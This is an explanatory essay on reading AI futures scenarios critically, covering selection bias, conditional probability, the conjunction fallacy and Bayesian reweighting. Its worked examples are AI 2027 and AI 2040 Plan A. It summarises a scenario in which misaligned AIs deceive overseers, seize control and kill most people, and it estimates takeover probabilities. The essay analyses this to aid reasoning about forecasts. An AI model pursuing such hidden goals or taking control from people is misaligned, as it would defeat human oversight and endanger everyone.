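# How to read AI scenarios critically when the available ones are a skewed sample

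## AI scenarios and why the available ones are a skewed sample

An AI scenario is a detailed account of one way artificial intelligence could develop, usually told as a sequence of dated events. Military planners and policy analysts have written scenarios on other subjects since the 1950s. Companies later adopted the method, and computer scientists came to it late. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich et al., 2025) reviewed 59 papers that used scenarios to explore new technologies, and found about two a year from 2015 to 2020 but 15 in 2024. Of the 59 papers, 21 were mainly about AI, and 20 of those dated from 2022 or later. Outside universities, a handful of long scenarios about advanced AI now reach a far wider public. Reading them critically means asking whether the story is plausible, and also why it reached the reader when other possible stories did not.

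### Scenarios, forecasts, recommendations and warnings

A forecast states how likely an event is, or when it is expected, in a way that can later be checked. "There is a 30% chance of rain in Leeds tomorrow" is a forecast. A scenario describes the rainy day, with its cancelled match and flooded underpass, and may not include a probability. Brookings' *The rise of the futurists* describes going from forecasts to scenarios as a move from probabilistic to "possibilistic" thinking, in which people imagine unexpected outcomes and focus on their impact.

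A recommendation sets out what people should do. A warning describes something bad so that people can prevent it. Accuracy is an awkward test of a warning, because if the warning works, the events it describes don't happen. Barnett and colleagues use a scheme from the futures literature that divides scenarios into predictive (what will happen?), explorative (what can happen?) and normative (how can we reach a given target?). The scheme has no separate category for warnings, most of which are explorative scenarios with a bad ending.

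Actual texts mix these purposes, as four well-known ones show.

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote *What 2026 looks like*, an imagined history of 2022 through 2026. He wrote it one year at a time, assuming that what he had written for the earlier years had happened. He said it was as realistic as he could make it, but he fully expected the real world to diverge from it quickly.

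*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) used the same method on a larger scale, with about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. The story follows a fictional company to superhuman AI and then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The authors call it their best guess and say it is not a recommendation.

The AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo founded, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, and this scenario *is* a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both scenarios, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario assumes America makes only good choices and everybody else behaves as they naturally would.

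In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It is a scenario only in a loose sense, because it has no dated events. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they mean "normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction and a prescription.

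### Base rates, conditional probabilities, modes and medians

A base rate is how often something has happened in a class of comparable past cases. If a builder has fitted twenty kitchens and finished fourteen of them late, the base rate of lateness is 70%, which is a better first guess for the next kitchen than the builder's own schedule. The twenty kitchens are the reference class, and the rate may change if the class includes only large kitchens.

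A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. A traveller changing planes might have a 5% chance of missing her second flight overall, but an 80% chance if her first plane lands an hour late. Even if the 80% is correct, she can't learn from it how often the first plane is late. Likewise, the later chapters of a scenario depend on the earlier ones.

The mode is the most likely value, and the median is the value with half the probability on each side. Suppose that of 100 parcels, 30 arrive on the second day, 18 on the third and 15 on the fourth, and the rest are spread over the following weeks. The mode is day two, but the median is day four, because only 48 parcels have arrived by the end of day three. Two people who agree about when the parcels arrive can therefore give different answers if one reports the mode and the other the median.

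This matters for the texts above. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* to head off a misunderstanding: 2027 had been their modal year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work), and their medians were somewhat later. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they describe the "median outcome", and attach no probabilities to it. So part of the distance between the two texts comes from the choice of statistic, although a great deal of real disagreement is left over. (A median also needs values that can stand in a line. Years can. Whole societies can't, so "median outcome" is a looser phrase than it sounds.)

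### Three filters between possible futures and a reader

The scenarios a reader is likely to come across form the available set. A possible future enters this set only if someone chooses to write it down, it works as a story, and people pass it on. Each of these filters can produce a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases are not a random sample.

*Publication biases toward shorter predictions* (AI Impacts, 2015) argues that people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to say so publicly, partly because people tend to state beliefs that they think others do not share. Surveys should suffer less from this bias, since they also collect answers from people who would never have volunteered one. The median dates from surveys were later than those from public statements, by less than a decade. This is weak evidence, because the research group AI Impacts called the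 comparison "rough and non-rigorous", did not try to control for most variables, and last updated the page in 2017.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes a second argument of the same kind, that people who expect fast progress are more likely to enter the field, so even well-informed experts lean towards early dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), repeats the point about selection but cites AI Impacts for it, so it doesn't add a separate argument.

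The evidence so far is about dates. There is even less evidence on whether writers lean towards good or bad outcomes. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *AI's Impact by 2040*, most of the experts wrote mainly about challenges, though many also described gains.

Slow futures may also be scarce among the available scenarios for a reason unrelated to their probability. Someone who expects 2031 to look much like 2030 has little to write about 2031. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, reject a fast takeoff (a quick passage from AI that automates AI research to AI far beyond human ability), and therefore see no use in picturing a world further ahead than the one they describe. Sarma and colleagues grant that a long stagnation in AI remains plausible, but say that they do not develop that scenario in detail.

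The best-documented case of this first filter is *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The team listed 25 factors that could shape advanced AI and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations. It discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and developed the rest into five core scenarios, each with two endings. The team discarded a world with powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. That is sensible for a policy exercise, but it means that a reader who counted scenarios would find misuse in every one with powerful open-weight models, and the count would reflect only the team's decision.

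These texts can be closely related. On the same methods page, the team names *What 2026 looks like* among its inspirations and says it gathered informal feedback through contact with the *AI 2027* project. Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote three of the four example texts above. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists six authors for Plan A, four of whom are also credited on *AI 2027*.

The second filter is readability. Kokotajlo observed in *What 2026 looks like* that the author of most stories picks an ending and then arranges events to reach it, whereas reality "isn't trying to entertain anyone". Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, lists similar pressures on novels and films. Writers need to entertain because their income depends on popularity, and they need to give AI a body because an android is easier to show than an algorithm or a network. Avin argues that these pressures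 exist but does not measure them, and he is writing about fiction, so applying his argument to researched scenarios requires a further inference.

A few admissions from scenario writers suggest that the step is fair. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* "in an engaging style" and that the fun parts are his. They wrote the first ending without aiming for a particular outcome, but wrote the second to show a more hopeful one. In Plan A, people hand some powers of government to AIs in 2040, and the leap to superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander, speaking only for himself, writes on Astral Codex Ten that this quick succession is "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs of that world wanted until 2100 to be sure of their safety, people should give it to them. He adds that the team moved its account of how to divide up the galaxies out of the main text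 for fear of putting off Washington policymakers. So concerns about story and audience do change the dates and contents of scenarios, though these examples can't show how much they do so in general.

What people pass on also skews the sample. Avin notes that attention to fiction is heavily skewed towards the most popular works, and borrows the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" for a debate that keeps returning to utopian and dystopian extremes. The magazine Prospect called *AI as Normal Technology* important, "if much less hyped" than the work of Kokotajlo and others like him. That is one journalist's impression. Newspaper coverage offers something closer to a measurement, because newspapers decide every day which stories about AI to print.

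### A measurement from the news

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, studied 12,924 English-language articles that twelve outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East published between January 2022 and September 2024. Of these, 8,924 were about AI. The other 4,000, a thousand from each region, covered other topics and served as a comparison. They used two language models on each article to state its moral in one sentence, reduce the moral to a few keywords and rate the sentiment as negative, neutral or positive. They counted an article as cautionary if any of its keywords appeared on a list that included "risk", "safety" and "privacy".

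North American articles about AI were more often cautionary than those from the other regions, by 15.1 percentage points. General negativity, rather than particular worry about AI, accounts for about two thirds of this gap. The estimated chance of a negative rating was 33.1% for North American AI articles, against 12.8 to 14.7% in the other regions. For articles on other subjects, it was 40.8% in North America and 14.9 to 24.5% elsewhere. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for sentiment, the gap in caution fell from 15.1 points to 5.0. The adjusted gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn.

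The exact split is tentative because the study is observational and the two models agreed only moderately on keywords. The sentiment prompts in the appendix are also about how a story represents *AI*, not how gloomy it is overall, so the adjustment may remove some worry about AI along with the general gloom. And the sample consists of news articles from before *AI 2027* came out, not scenarios. Still, the study shows how careful news readers in Toronto and Delhi could form different ideas of what "everyone" thinks about AI, partly because of how their newspapers write in general.

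### Two limits, and the reader's problem

A scenario from a skewed sample can still be true. Newspapers report plane crashes and ignore the thousands of safe landings, which can mislead readers about how dangerous flying is, but the crashes still happened. *What 2026 looks like* passed through all three filters. Collier (2026) reviewed it with its author in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and found much of it "frighteningly accurate", with some clear misses, such as its prediction of a flood of AI propaganda.

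The skew doesn't always run towards alarm; its direction depends on what a person reads. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain about speculative books and essays in which AGI dissolves every human institution and leaves only progress. The futures magazine Farsight finds that some public intellectuals promote one-sidedly bleak futures and others one-sidedly rosy ones. Someone who reads mostly technology investors would need to correct in the opposite direction from someone who reads mostly safety researchers.

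Even if readers knew which way the sample was skewed, they could not estimate probabilities by counting scenarios. Someone who has read *What 2026 looks like*, both endings of *AI 2027*, Plan A and *AI as Normal Technology* has read five stories. AI takes control from humanity in one of them, the race ending of *AI 2027*, but this does not make the chance 20%. If Kokotajlo and colleagues had never written the hopeful ending, the share would have been one in four, but the actual risk would have been no higher.

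## Reading a scenario as conditional on its premises

A reader can roughly estimate how probable a scenario is by breaking it into the conditions it depends on, but not by counting scenarios. For example, a scenario's ending might follow if AI automates programming by a certain date, if that speeds up AI research enough, and if the resulting systems have the wrong goals. An author can reason well at every step and still end up with an improbable story, because each condition lowers the probability of the whole.

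### The procedure

The arithmetic is the chain rule of probability. For three events A, B and C it reads

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and longer chains continue in the same way. Take the traveller from the previous section, who has an 80% chance of missing her second flight if her first plane lands an hour late. If 5% of first planes are that late, the chance of a late plane *and* a missed flight is 5% × 80% = 4%. Her overall chance of missing the second flight was 5%, so the remaining 1% comes from other causes, such as a long passport queue. (That 1% will matter later.)

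For a scenario, the procedure goes like this:

1. State the claim. "Events go roughly as in the race ending of *AI 2027*" and "AI takes control from humanity at some point" are different claims with very different probabilities.
2. List the premises, meaning the events without which the later ones wouldn't happen. Colourful details stay off the list unless something depends on them. Five or so is plenty.
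3. Mark each premise as argued or assumed. If the author gives reasons or data that a reader can check, the premise is argued. If the story just says that it happens, it is assumed, which doesn't make it false but leaves the reader to look for evidence elsewhere.
4. Going through the story in order, give each premise a probability on the supposition that all the earlier ones came true.
5. Multiply, then vary the numbers one at a time.

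Assuming the earlier premises are true is harder than it sounds. Someone who doubts that AI will automate programming before 2050 has to imagine being wrong about that and ask what else they would probably be wrong about.

### How the authors of AI 2027 built it

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. After finishing the race ending, they wrote the hopeful one as a branch "starting from roughly the same premises".

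In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland describes how the story relates to the forecasts published with it. The team forecast computing power early and copied those forecasts into the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later. They influenced the spacing of some milestones, but moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so Lifland says these forecasts mainly explain the team's reasoning. The timelines supplement is therefore a defence, possibly a good one, of a date that was already in the draft.

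The team tried for a while to write a hopeful ending in which a slowdown would turn out well even if making AI safe took much longer than a few months, but they couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. In the published version, the leading company slows down for a few months and this happens to be enough. Lifland agrees that humanity is luckier in this ending than it should expect to be. He gives several reasons for including it anyway, one of which was a worry that a single ending would make the team look more certain than it was.

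### Five premises and some made-up numbers

Lifland's plot summary is short, so its premises are easy to pick out. In 2027 the fictional company OpenBrain comes close to automating all its programming, and China steals its leading model. AI then improves itself, and about a year after automating coding it is far better than the best humans at every intellectual task. The AIs are misaligned, meaning their goals conflict with what people want. Staff notice warning signs, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on, and by 2030 the AIs run nearly everything and kill almost everyone.

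Someone reading this in April 2025 might have filled in the following table. The probabilities are invented only to show the arithmetic.

| Premise | Argued or assumed | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coding:* AI fully automates programming in 2027 | Argued, in the timelines forecast | 20% | 20% |
| *Takeoff:* superintelligence follows within about a year | Argued, in the takeoff forecast | 40% | 8% |
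| *Misalignment:* the AIs have conflicting goals and nobody has fixed this by the time of the vote | Partly argued, in a supplement on AI goals | 60% | 4.8% |
| *Race:* the committee votes to carry on | Mostly assumed, with some help from tabletop exercises | 65% | 3.1% |
| *Takeover:* the AIs take control from humanity | Argued in the story itself | 75% | 2.3% |

The premises with the lowest probabilities are worth the most scrutiny, because revising them can raise the result the most. Raising the probability of takeover to 100% would only increase the result from 2.3% to 3.1%, but doing the same for coding in 2027 would increase it to nearly 12%.

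A detail belongs on the list of premises only if the takeover depends on it. In the story, the AIs come to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any purpose. Lifland recalls giving that specific outcome a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%, and says the team forced itself to choose something concrete. Adding it as a sixth premise would push the combined probability below half a percent, but it doesn't belong on the list because many other goals would also allow the takeover. The bioweapon doesn't belong there either, since it is only the mechanism the team picked, and Lifland regards the outcome as "overdetermined" by that stage.

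If the committee votes to slow down in the other 35% of cases, and the slowdown works 60% of the time, the hopeful ending has a probability of 4.8% × 35% × 60%, or about 1%. Both endings depend on the same premises, which have a 4.8% chance of all holding, so the other 95% of the probability lies in futures that neither ending describes.

Two endings don't test the premises they share. If a reader lowers the probability of automated coding in 2027 from 20% to 5%, the race ending falls to 0.6% and the hopeful one to 0.25%, but the ratio between them stays the same. Comparing the endings can teach a reader about the vote and its consequences, but not about coding, takeoff or misalignment. *AI 2027* doesn't follow the branches in which those premises fail. Its endings are a good case and a bad case within one fairly specific kind of world, though readers may finish it feeling that they have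 seen the good and bad cases for AI in general.

An argued premise can also be poorly supported by the evidence given for it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calls the timelines appendix "thoughtful", but points out that only one of its three forecasters (one of them a team) was even 50% confident of superhuman coding by 2027. He also complains that the scenario gives no argument for its opening claim that the impact of superhuman AI will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. Step 3 should produce observations like these, which are useful whatever one thinks of his wider case.

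### The likeliest year and the likeliest next step

The title of *AI 2027* is easy to misread because it gives the authors' modal year, and their medians were later. Ryuta Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide from a Japanese consultancy, reports that when the team finished *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and the other authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. So each of them thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027. Lifland says 2027 was near Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but his median moved later before they published.

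As with the parcels in the previous section, this is coherent, but the modal year can also be unlikely. Suppose a forecaster puts 2% on 2025, 8% on 2026, 14% on 2027, 12% on 2028, 10% on 2029 and 8% on 2030, and leaves 46% for later years or never. Her mode is 2027 and her median is 2030, but she puts 86% on something other than 2027. The mode tends to come before the median in forecasts of this sort because the early dates can't fall before the present, while the late ones can stretch over decades.

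The authors now vary the year between scenarios. Kokotajlo said on a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare that the team wants its scenarios to have different default dates because it is uncertain about timelines. Plan A uses 2030, the median forecast of its lead author, Thomas Larsen, although Kokotajlo expects superintelligence sooner.

The difference between "most likely" and "likely" also grows as a story gets longer. Kokotajlo describes *AI 2027* as "our best guess at each moment" of the most likely continuation. Suppose a writer does this at ten points and is well enough informed that the chosen continuation has a 70% chance each time. The whole story then has a probability of 0.7^10, or about 2.8%. It might still be more probable than any other story told in the same detail, but no story that detailed can be very probable.

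Lifland raises a subtler problem in the opposite direction. If each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event, a writer who always chooses the likeliest next month will never include one. But the chance of three years passing without any such event is 0.97^36, or about 33%. The uneventful story is likelier than any other particular sequence of months, but there is a two-in-three chance that it leaves out something extraordinary. Lifland says that the team tried to avoid this and probably didn't go far enough, though he adds that including more wild events would have made the scenario easier to criticize. He therefore describes the method a little more loosely than Kokotajlo does, as making the scenario as detailed as they could while keeping it plausible, with some allowance for surprises.

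A reader can object that a detailed scenario contains improbable events or that it contains too few of them, and both objections can be right about the same scenario.

### The conjunction fallacy

Adding detail to a story makes it less probable, but often makes it more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Their best-known example describes Linda, a 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most people judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this error, rating "A and B" as more probable than B alone, the conjunction fallacy.

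A less famous experiment in the same paper is closer to AI scenarios. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some time in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, even though its scenario required an additional event.

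The likely explanation is that the invasion of Poland supplied a cause for the diplomatic break, which is hard to picture without one. A scenario also supplies causes for its events throughout, which makes them easier to picture.

The experiment doesn't show which group was further from the truth, however. Nobody saw both questions, so no analyst contradicted himself. Perhaps the invasion story made the second group too confident, or perhaps the first group guessed too low because they failed to think of an invasion or anything else that might lead to a break. In that case a scenario could improve a reader's estimate of the outcome by showing them a route they had overlooked. But a scenario can never justify rating the route as more likely than the outcome.

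Marcus cites the Linda problem against *AI 2027*, remarking that people love concrete, vivid scenarios but are poor at estimating probabilities from them. This is a fair warning to readers but a weaker criticism of the scenario's writers, because someone commits the conjunction fallacy only by rating a detailed story as more probable than one of its parts. Lifland instead says that many of the specific details are individually unlikely, and that the team tried to be right about the main points, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement.

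### When multiplying gives too low a number

Marcus then supposes that the dark ending needs eight developments and gives each a 5% chance. He treats them "for simplicity" as statistically independent and multiplies to get 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹, or about one in 26 billion. He concludes that he is far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

Marcus's figure is so small almost entirely because he treats the eight developments as independent. His examples of such longshots include making AI agents reliable and giving them a new kind of memory. These would tend to arrive together, because whatever produces one of them (more money, better methods, more capable AI researchers) helps with the others. If the first development keeps his 5% chance, but each of the other seven has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the product is 0.4%, about a hundred million times his figure. Both 5% and 70% are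 invented, so 0.4% isn't an estimate either. But his method can't support a comparison with asteroids when dropping one simplifying assumption changes the answer that much.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone splits an event into many stages, gives each a reasonable-looking probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. According to Yudkowsky, people do this badly because they don't really assume the earlier stages have succeeded when they estimate the later ones, are reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100%, and forget that the event may be able to happen without one of the stages.

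His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about even odds at each, and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump won, which doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since things with a 2% chance do happen. But the reasoning had a flaw that made this sober-looking calculation more misleading than the wild story. A candidate who has survived four stages has shown himself to be much stronger than people thought, so his odds at the fifth should be better than even.

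The most elaborate case about AI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders. They set a high bar: AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of a human. They then multiplied ten conditional probabilities:

- inventing the algorithms: 60%
- making AIs that learn faster than humans: 40%
- getting the running cost below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker: 16%
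- building cheap, capable robots in large numbers: 60%
- expanding the supply of chips and electricity enormously: 46%
- avoiding derailment by regulation (70%), by delays that AI itself causes (90%), by war (70%), by pandemics (90%) and by severe depressions (95%)

Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.4%. Critics called this a textbook multiple-stage fallacy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had a reasonable defence. Unlike Marcus, they stated each probability as conditional on the earlier ones. They also invited readers to put in their own numbers, and said it would be difficult to get above 10%.

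A reader who takes up the invitation might judge that, in a world that already has the algorithms, fast learning is 80% likely and low running costs 50%. If all of that exists, AI can help to design robots and chip factories, so the reader might put those at 90% and 80%. If the combined chance of avoiding all five derailments also rises from 38% to 60%, the answer is about 10%, roughly 26 times the original, although no single change looks outlandish. So Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were right that getting far above 10% takes quite optimistic inputs, and their critics were right that "less than 1%" was much less solid than it looked. Small errors in the same direction compound, so if each of ten estimates is a fifth too low, the product is too low by a factor of about nine.

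Their high bar also limits what the 0.4% estimate can be used for. An intelligence explosion like the one in *AI 2027* begins with AI that does AI research, which doesn't require cheap robots, so 0.4% is not an estimate of the chance of such an explosion.

### Adding up the routes

Marcus says that if any single step fails, "the entire scenario falls apart". This is true of the scenario as written. Elsewhere he makes a different claim, that a late step would push everything back by years if not decades. If the same events happened in 2034, *AI 2027* would have got the dates wrong, but that would probably not reassure the people living through them.

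To judge an outcome, a reader has to add up the routes to it, just as the traveller's 5% included 1% from passport queues. Return to the invented numbers, and ask how likely it is that AI takes control from humanity by 2045, in any way at all. Suppose that the chance of AI automating programming by 2040 is 80%, and keep the 40% chance of a fast takeoff after that. In a fast takeoff, there are now two routes to disaster:

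- misaligned AI and a vote to race, followed by takeover: 60% × 65% × 75% = 29%
- misaligned AI and a slowdown that fails: 60% × 35% × 40% = 8%

That makes about 38%. If takeoff is slower, which has a 60% probability, let the chance of a takeover be 10%. The total is 80% × (40% × 38% + 60% × 10%), or 17%.

The race ending had a probability of 2.3%, while the outcome it depicts, an AI takeover, has a 17% probability of happening by 2045. The second figure is about seven times as high because it includes takeovers in other years and through other sequences of events. Likewise, the hopeful ending had a 1% chance, but on the same numbers the chance of no takeover by 2045 is 83%, nearly all of it through histories that *AI 2027* doesn't describe. The low probability of a particular story is therefore a poor reason to relax about a bad outcome or despair of a good one.

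### Plan A: a premise the authors want to make true

*AI 2040: Plan A* needs to be read differently because its central premise is something its authors are asking governments to do. Axios' *First look* (2026), a news report from launch day, quotes the authors as recommending an "international deal between all major world powers". The AI Futures Project considers the plan plausible enough to aim for. According to Hamamoto, the authors present adopting the plan as a recommendation and what follows from adopting it as a prediction.

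How likely governments are to adopt the plan is a separate question from how likely it is to work if they do. The story assumes good choices only from America, so China's consent is one of its predictions. According to Astral Codex Ten, the authors think China would accept because it has similar fears about AI and is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Dave Friedman counters in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Chinese leaders might understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI under foreign inspection. He also objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't simply stipulate the political change on which the policy depends. That objection succeeds against anyone who cites Plan A as evidence that a deal is achievable. It has less force against using the scenario to test what would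 happen after a deal, which is legitimate even if a deal is unlikely.

Such testing can turn up problems. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret having almost nothing important happen in the story before the agreement with China, since he now thinks serious regulation at home would make an agreement easier to get. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog found two further unstated premises: that by 2028 politicians will see AI as inseparable from competition with China, and that the US government won't take over the AI companies.

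Published reports disagree on how likely the authors think the plan is. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the summary of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, gives 5 to 20% for "Plan A (or something like it)". Hamamoto and Friedman both give 3 to 15%. Hamamoto traces this range to *Comparing Possible Plans*, a supplement on the scenario's own website, and says it covers the separate estimates of five authors. The 3 to 15% range is better documented, and the wording may explain the difference, since "something like it" covers more futures than Plan A alone. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo had also changed his own estimate by early August.

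Hamamoto also reports the supplement's figures for the alternatives. The first column of numbers is the range across the five authors. The other two are Lifland's estimates of what would happen if the United States attempted each plan starting in early 2029. He is "very much not confident" in the precise values.

| Plan | Chance that it happens | If attempted, chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | If attempted, chance of a great future |
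|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects and spend the extra lead on safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

All five authors consider the race the likeliest course, so the scenario they published is one that they expect not to happen.

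The table makes it easy to confuse a conditional probability with an overall one, and Hamamoto is admirably open about having done so. The first version of his article gave 42% as the team's estimated chance of success. He later corrected this: 42% is Lifland's chance of a great future *if* the plan is attempted, and the chance of its happening is a separate 3 to 15%. Multiplied together, they give a chance of between 1.3 and 6.3% that Plan A happens and leads to a great future. For the race, the same sum gives 2.5 to 5%. (These are rough, because they combine one author's estimates with the range of five.)

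Friedman reports that the authors' analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. The chance that governments adopt Plan A and keep it in good order for a decade, as they do in the story, is therefore between about 2 and 8%. Multiplying Lifland's 42% by the chance that the deal survives would count the risk of collapse twice, because that figure is for attempting the plan and presumably already allows for attempts that break down.

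Numbers this low would damage a forecast, but they matter less for a recommendation, because the aim is to raise them. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, whose first reaction was that "too many low probability things have to go right". Hobbhahn says he took this to mean that the plan was unrealistic, and only later saw the more obvious reading, that the problem is very hard. Zvi adds that a scenario with no unlikely events would be even less likely, which is also Lifland's point about the 3% months.

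Reading a plan as conditional on its premises doesn't fully excuse unlikely premises. Readers should still prefer a plan that depends on fewer unlikely things if it does nearly as well, but they can only make that comparison if they can tell a plan's aims from its predictions. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of Plan A, found the two hard to separate, and Zvi says many other readers did too. Larsen responded by pointing to a supplement that sorts the aspirational parts from the realistic ones.

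## How much a selected set of scenarios can teach

Breaking a scenario into its premises works on one text at a time. Someone who has read several can also consider them as a set of stories that people chose to write and pass on. If most of them end badly, that is evidence about the future, but usually weaker evidence than it feels like. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, can be used to work out how weak it is.

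### What the existence of a text shows

For a claim C and a text T that supports it, Bayes' rule reads

P(C given T) = P(T given C) × P(C) / P(T)

The same equation holds with "not C" in place of C. Dividing the first by the second removes P(T) and leaves the rule in its odds form:

odds of C after T = odds of C before T × P(T given C) / P(T given not C)

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. T is the event that the text reached the reader. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the chance that such a text would reach the reader if its claim were true, divided by the chance that it would if the claim were false.

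Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to an invented claim, that AI trading systems will cause a banking crisis before 2035. A thriller publisher then brings out a novel about such a crisis. Such novels sell, so assume the chance of its being published was 90% if the crisis is coming and 88% if it isn't. The ratio of those two chances is 1.02, so the reader's 10% should rise to 10.2%.

Now suppose the warning comes from a bank's risk officer who has seen the trading systems' records and writes what she believes. Suppose also that there was a 60% chance she would give the warning if a crisis was coming, and a 20% chance if not. Her warning is then three times as likely if a crisis is coming, so it raises the odds of a crisis from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a rise in probability from 10% to 25%.

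The officer can't observe a 2033 crisis when she writes in 2026, so her ratio depends on the evidence available to her then and on her candour. Suppose her evidence points the right way 70% of the time. If she publishes a warning half the time when the evidence looks bad, and never when it looks good, the chance of a warning is 35% if the crisis is coming and 15% if it isn't, a ratio of 2.3. But if she publishes warnings half the time whatever the evidence, because warnings bring speaking invitations, the ratio falls to 1. Readers then learn nothing about the crisis from the fact that she published a warning, even though her evidence is as good as before.

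It also matters whether the reader chose the author in advance or came across the scenario after it was written. Suppose 200 people could write a banking-crisis scenario, and each has a 6% chance of doing so if the crisis is coming and a 2% chance if it isn't. Any one of them is three times as likely to write it if the crisis is coming. But the chance that at least one of the 200 writes it is almost 100% if the crisis is coming and 98% if it isn't, a ratio of only 1.02. The existence of a detailed scenario is therefore almost no evidence that the crisis will happen, even when every writer is sincere and fairly well informed. The number of such scenarios would be informative (about 12 if the crisis is coming, about 4 if it isn't), but a reader who sees only the two or three most popular ones doesn't know how many there are.

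The absence of a warning is also evidence. If the reader expected to hear from the risk officer and no warning comes, the ratio is 40% to 80%, or a half, and the 10% should drop to about 5%. Few people make this adjustment, because they have nothing to read that would prompt it.

### Reweighting twenty scenarios

The same reasoning gives a correction for a whole set. Imagine a reader who has found 20 scenarios, of which 16 end in catastrophe and 4 don't, and suppose that a writer with a catastrophe in mind is eight times likelier to write it up than a writer with any other ending in mind. Each catastrophe then stands for an eighth as many imagined futures as each of the other stories. Dividing by the weights gives

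- catastrophe: 16 / 8 = 2
- other endings: 4 / 1 = 4

so the share of catastrophes falls from 80% to 2 out of 6, or a third.

The result depends heavily on the factor of eight, which is invented. With a factor of four, the corrected share of catastrophes would be 50%, and with sixteen it would be 20%. Nobody seems to have measured the real factor for AI scenarios. The small counts add more uncertainty, because the four other stories now make up two thirds of the weighted total. If one of them had ended in catastrophe instead, the corrected share would be 41%.

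Readers can also easily correct for one bias and forget another. Fergnani, in *Why Public Intellectuals Promote an Overly Simplistic Future*, argues that wholly bright futures, like wholly dark ones, attract more attention than balanced analysis. This is his opinion as a foresight researcher, and he offers no measurement. But if he is right, and three of the four other stories are utopias that are also eight times likelier to appear, while the last describes a mixed future, the weights become 2 for catastrophe, 0.375 for utopia and 1 for the mixed future. Catastrophe's share then goes back up to 59%. So a reader who discounts only the dark scenarios may end up further from the right answer than if they had made no correction.

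Reweighting can at best recover the mix of endings these writers would have produced if they had been equally likely to write up every kind of ending they imagined. Even a correct result, such as one third, would be the share of stories with a given ending. It would match the probability of that ending only if writers imagine futures in proportion to how likely they are.

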